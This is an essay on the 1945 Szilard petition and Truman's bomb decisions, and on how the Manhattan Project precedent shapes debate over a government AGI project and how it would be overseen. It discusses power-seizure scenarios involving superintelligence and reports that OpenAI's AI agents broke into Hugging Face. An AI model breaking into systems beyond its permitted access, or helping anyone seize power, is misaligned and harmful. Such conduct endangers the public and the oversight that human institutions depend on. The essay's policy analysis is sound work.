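The July 3 version of Szilard's petition, printed in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". The body of the petition left open that he might reconsider if the United States announced its surrender terms and Japan still refused them. It called the bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it.

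Szilard then softened the text to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 17, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, Truman was to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. The final version left out the line about annihilating cities. Compton later exaggerated when he said that the first version had demanded a complete ban. Kirstein, however, understates the change in calling the two versions nearly the same, since the final one moved the conditions into the request itself. Neither version asked for a demonstration or for an explicit warning about the bomb.

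Seventy people at the Met Lab signed the July 17 text of the Szilard petition. People who say that about 150 scientists signed it are also counting two separate petitions from Oak Ridge. Eighteen people there signed one asking for a warning, and at least 67 signed the other, asking for a demonstration. Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge, counted about 152 signatures across the three petitions, while Kirstein's figures add up to 157.

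Not all the scientists supported Szilard's petition, and the Army limited its circulation. Two Oak Ridge scientists wrote a counterpetition accusing Szilard of endangering security. Military authorities stopped his petition from circulating there because, they said, it implied that the bomb was nearly ready. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it, arguing that scientists should not apply political pressure. Compartmentalization also reduced the number of possible signers.

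Groves, who controlled the petition's route to Washington, was meanwhile looking for evidence against Szilard, who wrote it. On July 4 he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asking what he and Szilard had discussed in Washington in May 1943. Dannen (1995) points out in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* that if Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness" and that Szilard had refused to answer a question about his work. Groves's letter does not mention the petition, and he had kept Szilard under surveillance before it existed, so the inquiry may have grown out of their older quarrel.

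### The petition and the strike order

Colleagues persuaded Szilard to send the petition through official channels. To protect the signers, he sealed the signed copy in an envelope and asked that only someone authorized to open the president's mail read it. While the petition moved up the chain of command, the Army was preparing the order to attack.

| Date in 1945 | The petition | The attack |
|---|---|---|
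| July 19 | Szilard gives it to Compton | Truman and Stimson are at the Potsdam conference in Germany |
| July 22–24 | Compton writes to Nichols about it on July 24 | General Marshall asks for a draft order, and Groves writes it |
| July 25 | Nichols sends it to Groves | Marshall and Stimson approve the order, and General Thomas Handy signs it |
| August 1 | Groves's office delivers it to Stimson's office | The first attack is days away, depending on the weather |
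| August 6 | It is in a secret file | The United States bombs Hiroshima |

The strike order named four possible targets (Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki) and directed the air force to drop further bombs as soon as the project had them ready. Air force commanders seem to have wanted a formal order because they were unwilling to take responsibility for the first attack.

Nichols had recommended forwarding the papers to Truman "with the proper comments", which he thought would help keep the scientists within official channels. He maintained that the papers broadly supported the Army's plans. Groves kept them for about a week. Stimson was back in Washington by August 1, but Harrison put the papers in the secret file, and no evidence shows that Stimson read them. In a May 1946 memo, Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, wrote that the petition had been withheld because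 the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to speak through the Scientific Panel, and the president was abroad. Arneson did not name who made the decision to withhold it.

The president's absence was a poor excuse, because a courier had taken Groves's report on the Trinity test to Stimson and Truman in Potsdam within three days. The argument about the panel was better, because the panel had reported that scientists disagreed. But three of its four members ran project laboratories, all four had endorsed military use, and they had written their advice a month before the poll and the final petition.

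Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima. Groves had it classified as secret, and an officer explained that readers might otherwise conclude that dissent had slowed the project. It stayed secret until 1958. Army files contain lists sorting the signers into "important" and "not important". Kirstein found no evidence of a purge, although according to the museum's account, few signers could continue in weapons work after the war.

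Szilard did not expect the petition to change anything even if it reached Truman, and Gest agrees with the historian Barton Bernstein that the project's momentum was too great by then. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. He might also have thought that he had met the petition's main condition, because the United States, Britain and China published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration on July 26 and Japan's prime minister announced that his government would ignore them. The petition had not asked for the terms to mention the atomic bomb or the emperor's future, though a signer could have objected that the declaration left out both. If Truman understood what he was about to bomb, the petition would probably not have saved Hiroshima.

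### What Truman thought he had approved

Wellerstein argues that Truman did not understand that the target was a city. His main evidence is a journal entry that Truman wrote at Potsdam on July 25, the day Handy signed the strike order. Truman wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors", not women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". The day before, he and Stimson had agreed to spare Kyoto, the old capital. Stimson wrote in his diary that he feared destroying Kyoto would embitter the Japanese and push them toward the Soviet Union. Wellerstein thinks Truman mistook this choice between two cities for a decision to bomb a military base instead of a city.

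Other evidence fits this reading. Officials gave Truman a sample announcement that named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Wellerstein told the historian William Thomas, in *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history* (Thomas, 2026), that he had found no contemporaneous evidence that Truman saw the strike order, although most historians assume Truman did.

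Wellerstein also argues that Truman did not expect a second bomb so soon. On July 24 Stimson showed him a telegram giving the date of the first bomb "of tested type" as about August 6 and the second as about August 24. Those dates covered only the plutonium design tested at Trinity. The uranium bomb, which needed no full test, would be ready at almost the same time as the first plutonium bomb. A reader who missed the distinction would have expected more than two weeks between attacks, but the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9. *What You May Not Know About Truman* argues that Truman did not learn that Hiroshima was a city until August 8, when the Nagasaki mission was already under way.

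Many historians already accept part of this account. Groves described Truman's role as "one of noninterference", and Burr cites Bernstein and Robert Norris for the similar view that Truman inherited a plan and let it proceed. But Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that he made a real choice. To explain the journal entry, Bernstein and Richard Frank have suggested that Truman either failed to grasp the bomb's power or deceived himself about the target. Wellerstein makes the newer claim that the entry accurately records what Truman believed after talking to Stimson.

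Some of the record counts against Wellerstein's case. Stimson told Truman on June 6 that he was uneasy about killing civilians by bombing whole areas, so Truman knew that raids on Japan were killing civilians. Groves's April report described two types of bomb, both due in August. Truman (1945) also noted in the same journal entry that the Trinity explosion had knocked men down 10,000 yards away, so it is hard to see how he could have expected only soldiers to die. Wellerstein concedes that the record has gaps and that parts of his case are interpretation. His explanation of the schedule is plausible because the telegram was easy to misread, but his claim about Hiroshima depends more on trusting what Truman wrote in a private journal.

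If he is right, the lost petition matters more. Kirstein thinks Compton almost certainly sent the July 3 version to Washington along with the final one. The earlier version's line about the annihilation of cities might have led Truman to ask what kind of place Hiroshima was.

### The order of August 10

The day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves told Marshall in a memo that the next plutonium bomb was ahead of schedule and would be ready to drop after about August 17. Marshall wrote at the bottom, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Henry Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids".

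Bernstein and Sherwin have argued that the United States might have avoided the attack on Nagasaki if senior officials had kept control of the bombs instead of leaving it to Groves. Robert Maddox replies that a second attack was necessary because Japanese hardliners could have explained away the first. Under the strike order of July 25, commanders could keep dropping bombs as they became available unless someone in authority intervened. After August 10 they needed Truman's approval to drop another. A British embassy telegram, which the National Security Archive posted as *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017), describes Truman weighing a third atomic attack only hours before he received Japan's surrender.

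## How the precedent is used in the debate over a government AGI project

In May 2023, Samuel Hammond proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety in *Politico*, one of the early calls to copy the project for AI. He gave the details a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Under his plan, the Energy Department or another civilian agency would make the leading AI companies work together. Companies would have to train the riskiest models in government-owned data centers with no connection to outside networks.

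Hammond mainly wanted the Manhattan Project's speed and scale, but he also borrowed some of its secrecy. He put its cost at $24 billion in today's money and thought several billion would buy an early look at dangerous systems. Under his proposal, companies would disclose their plans in confidence and some of the data centers would be top secret, although outside scientists could study large models elsewhere. He also wanted to avoid "a drawn-out interagency process" and public comment periods, which are ordinary ways for outsiders to question a federal agency. The same month, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" that would have the bomb program's urgency but aim to build safe AI instead of a weapon.

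By November 2024 the US-China commission was using the comparison for a different purpose. It wanted a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse. The commission asked Congress to set up the program, so its proposal shared the Manhattan Project's ambition but not its concealment.

On February 25, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat at Oppenheimer's old desk and then told a press conference, "This is Manhattan Project 2," according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*. That November, in the executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to apply AI to scientific research, President Trump compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The original project was secret, and Wellerstein pointed out in 2013 that its security staff would have visited anyone who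 publicly called for an atomic bomb project during the war.

### The case for a government chain of command

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner focuses on who would command superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. He expects it to be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first, and thinks the head of a private company could use it to overthrow the government. Courts, elections and norms, such as generals refusing illegal orders, have restrained government power for centuries, but he writes that the special governance structures at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He probably means OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

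Aschenbrenner expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, most likely a joint venture or a set of defense contracts with the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models. In a footnote he writes that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, that a new project probably should not repeat this, and that the Senate should perhaps confirm its key officials. The history is slightly wrong, since seven congressional leaders knew by mid-1944 and Vice President Wallace had helped to set early policy, but the recommendation is sound. Senators had no vote on Groves's appointment, and a confirmation hearing would give them one. But a hearing happens only once, and senators would need regular information afterwards to know whether they had chosen well.

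He is less careful about allies. He offers the Quebec Agreement as a model for a coalition of democracies that would provide "helpful checks and balances", but that agreement gave Britain a veto that most of Congress did not know about.

The nuclear chain of command is also a less reassuring model than Aschenbrenner suggests. Gibbons points out that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, that members of Congress have proposed limits on this power, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Unlike a company's chief executive, the president is elected and can be impeached by Congress, but the final decision still belongs to one person.

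Aschenbrenner admits that hardly anyone has worked out what checks a government AGI project would need. Harris and Harris (2025) took up the problem in *America's Superintelligence Project* after interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and constitutional lawyers. Their plan and Hastings-Woodhouse's are much more detailed than Aschenbrenner's.

| Proposal | How overseers would learn what was happening | What they could stop | What it leaves open |
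|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Congress would know of the project, and the Senate might confirm its leaders | Congress could refuse the money | How the other checks would work |
| Harris and Harris | Constant direct contact with researchers, a duty to report problems, and protection for whistleblowers | Development, after a serious security breach or signs that control or oversight was failing | How many people must approve a major decision, and which decisions count as major |
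| Hastings-Woodhouse | Reports at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and when a model shows a listed dangerous ability | A board could block large training runs and internal uses of a model; any technical employee could order a short halt | How the government uses the finished AI |

The rule about direct contact addresses a weakness of the wartime project. Groves drafted reports that went to the president, and he held the Szilard petition for a week before it reached Stimson's office. Harris and Harris describe a similar problem at some frontier labs, where policy staff filter what government officials hear and researchers may not speak to officials themselves. Harris and Harris also want the leaders of a government AGI project to answer to elected representatives.

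They concede that these aims conflict with others, since checks slow a project down and security requires that few people know about its main decisions. They urge as much transparency as possible, but the published version of their report blacks out details of the capabilities the project would build to hold back America's rivals.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of civilian technical experts that Congress would create by law. She contrasts it with the Interim Committee, whose four scientists could only advise. If a board with similar powers had overseen the wartime project, Compton would have needed its approval before building his reactor in the middle of Chicago. The board would have been less help with the objections in the Franck Report, which concerned how the government planned to use a working weapon. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep such strategic decisions from the board so that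 it does not become too powerful.

### The case against a single project

Wellerstein wrote his 2013 essay about the habit of demanding a new Manhattan Project for every problem, long before AGI was a common topic in Washington. He argues that secrecy kept Congress out and also hid a fivefold increase in cost and a change of purpose. The project began as a deterrent against a German bomb, but its leaders came to assume, mostly without debate, that they would use the weapon first, and against Japan. They also gave little thought to what would follow. The United States ended the war without a coherent atomic policy and overestimated how long its monopoly would last.

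The Military Policy Committee was already discussing a Japanese fleet as a target in the spring of 1943, so the change of target was less of a late drift than this suggests. But Wellerstein is right that few people ever debated the move from deterrence to using the bomb, and an AGI project could change its purpose in the same way. The Manhattan Project comparison has itself changed purpose, from supporting safety research to supporting a race with China within eighteen months. Wellerstein allows for another Manhattan Project if a country faces a threat as serious as a Nazi atomic bomb seemed to be. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence in Chinese hands would be such a threat, so the two disagree about the danger as well as the history.

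In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue against centralizing without relying on the Manhattan Project as a precedent. They argue that if Western governments merged their AGI efforts, no rival developer would have both the skill and the motive to expose misconduct. The project would not have to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the White House than any one of several projects could be. Its designers could limit its authority and require it to share access, but those rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it became very powerful. Their best guess is that centralizing is "probably net bad", though they hold this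 view very tentatively. They say they could be wrong if, for example, the government could protect one project from theft but not several.

American history gives some support to the view that competition between companies is a sturdier check than government oversight. Congress created a strong committee to oversee atomic energy in 1946 and abolished it in 1977, and current law on secret military programs lets the defense secretary restrict a report to about a dozen legislators. But competition is sturdier only while the companies have similar capabilities. Forethought accepts in an appendix that one company might automate its own research and pull so far ahead that no rival could restrain it. It suggests preventing this with outside oversight and a duty to sell cheap access to nearly the best models, though a later government could drop those policies too.

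The choice also depends on how accountable the frontier labs are now. The share structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public gives outside shareholders almost no control, according to *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). A trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Outside authorities have more power over the labs. In November California sued OpenAI because the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times*'s *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Since August the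 European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). So outsiders can penalize the labs, whereas Groves answered mostly to people who had helped to build his project. But California acted only after the break-in, and a secret federal project might avoid even this much scrutiny, because it could classify its accidents and would have no product to sell in Europe.

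### Those who reject the comparison

In September 2026, Gibbons wrote that she thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts them only for showing the danger of giving enormous responsibility to single individuals, including the heads of AI companies as well as presidents. But a president who launches a missile causes the harm directly, while a company that releases a model gives it to many people, some of whom may misuse it later.

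In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose the Apollo program as a better model than the Manhattan Project. Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They estimate that each project cost about 0.4% of national output a year, or about $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to build one weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses. They argue that people will distrust AI if a small group develops it in secret, and point to nuclear power, which lost public support partly because of its association with weapons. Their Apollo-style program would pay for safety research, AI education and new power plants, and would use diplomacy to avoid a military race with China.

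An open program would at least let Congress and the public see what they were paying for, which most of Congress could not do in 1944. But Chessen and Martell say little about who could stop their program if it went wrong. Wellerstein recalls that many Americans at the time saw Apollo as expensive Cold War propaganda. The AI Now Institute complains that the AI industry's supporters invoke both Apollo and the Manhattan Project to make any limit on the companies look unpatriotic.

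Others object to the race itself. In March 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Scale AI's Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that a Manhattan Project approach could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). Hatz describes the alternative that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, in which each great power would hold back from seeking dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure. This would restrain a government project from outside without making it accountable to the country's citizens.

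Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, a reply to an Energy Department social media post, treats the wartime project as a warning. It argues that secrecy weakened democratic institutions and suppressed the scientists' dissent, and that nobody today can use a world war as an excuse.

### How writers on nationalization use it in 2026

The Manhattan Project plays only a marginal part in three arguments from 2026 about whether the government should take over the AI companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into national laboratories under congressional oversight if they fail as businesses, with public utilities running the computing. They do not mention the Manhattan Project. They also reject AGI as a goal, so they are asking for public AI rather than a government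 AGI project.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and its executives "con men cosplaying as Oppenheimers". He wants the government to seize the AI companies without compensation, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. He compares AI to the bomb to show how dangerous it is, but does not offer the Manhattan Project as a model for running it.

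On the other side, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute bases his case on telephone monopolies, airline regulation and state-owned companies. He cites OECD reports that found political interference in state-owned firms blurs responsibility and weakens accountability. He also notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. He fears that officials with similar power over AI companies would use it to control their models' output. This is a serious problem for Schneier and Sanders, who assume that public ownership would bring democratic control.

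One reason for the change may be that these writers are arguing about an industry. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies, and officials have reportedly discussed taking shares in some of them. The Manhattan Project had no shareholders or paying customers, so it offers little guidance on who should own such companies or receive their profits.

### Where the bomb and AGI differ

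Hatz lists many differences between AI and nuclear weapons, including AI's wide range of uses and the large role of private developers. She argues that the history is still useful, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Some of the differences would make a government AGI project easier to oversee than the Manhattan Project, and others harder.

The war gave officials their main reason for secrecy, and its end let Congress take control within a year. A long rivalry with China might never have such a clear end. Advocates of a government project expect a crisis as serious as a war. They may be right, but if the crisis had no clear end, officials would have a reason to postpone disclosure indefinitely. If Congress wants to know what a project is doing, it would be safer to settle the terms of disclosure before the work begins.

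The bomb was also a single weapon that required a fairly narrow set of decisions. Truman could take control of it with a single order on August 10, 1945. Harris and Harris note that people who operate nuclear weapons have few choices, mainly where to aim and whether to launch, while someone with access to an advanced AI system can ask it to do almost anything. A president could not personally approve every request, so overseers would need records of how staff used the system and rules about who could use it alone. Aschenbrenner argues that the military uses will come first and that private companies can develop civilian ones later. But even the military uses he describes, which range from hacking to drone defense, involve far more than one kind of decision.

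In 1942 the United States had no atomic industry, and the Army could create one without the public noticing. A government AGI project would begin with companies that millions of people already know, and it would need enormous amounts of electricity. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the United States could not hide a superintelligence project from its adversaries. Officials would therefore have little reason to hide the project's existence from Congress, but they could still hide what it was doing. Representative Engel could question the wartime project's housing and roads but not the bomb. Similarly, a legislator who toured a huge data center might learn nothing about whether the AI inside was safe.

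The last difference is the size of the workforce. The scientists who objected during the Manhattan Project did not change the outcome, but the project's huge workforce made it harder to conceal because rumors reached Congress. AGI could remove much of that pressure. Harris and Harris warn that automated research might leave a lab's most advanced work under the control of a few people, or even one. Lab insiders told them in February 2025 that AI was writing as much as half of their company's code. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), although engineers still directed and reviewed the work.

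In another footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that the chief executive of a private company could seize power without any help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. A government project carries the same danger. Aschenbrenner trusts the state partly because generals can refuse an illegal order, but that protection weakens if the president no longer needs many people to carry the order out.
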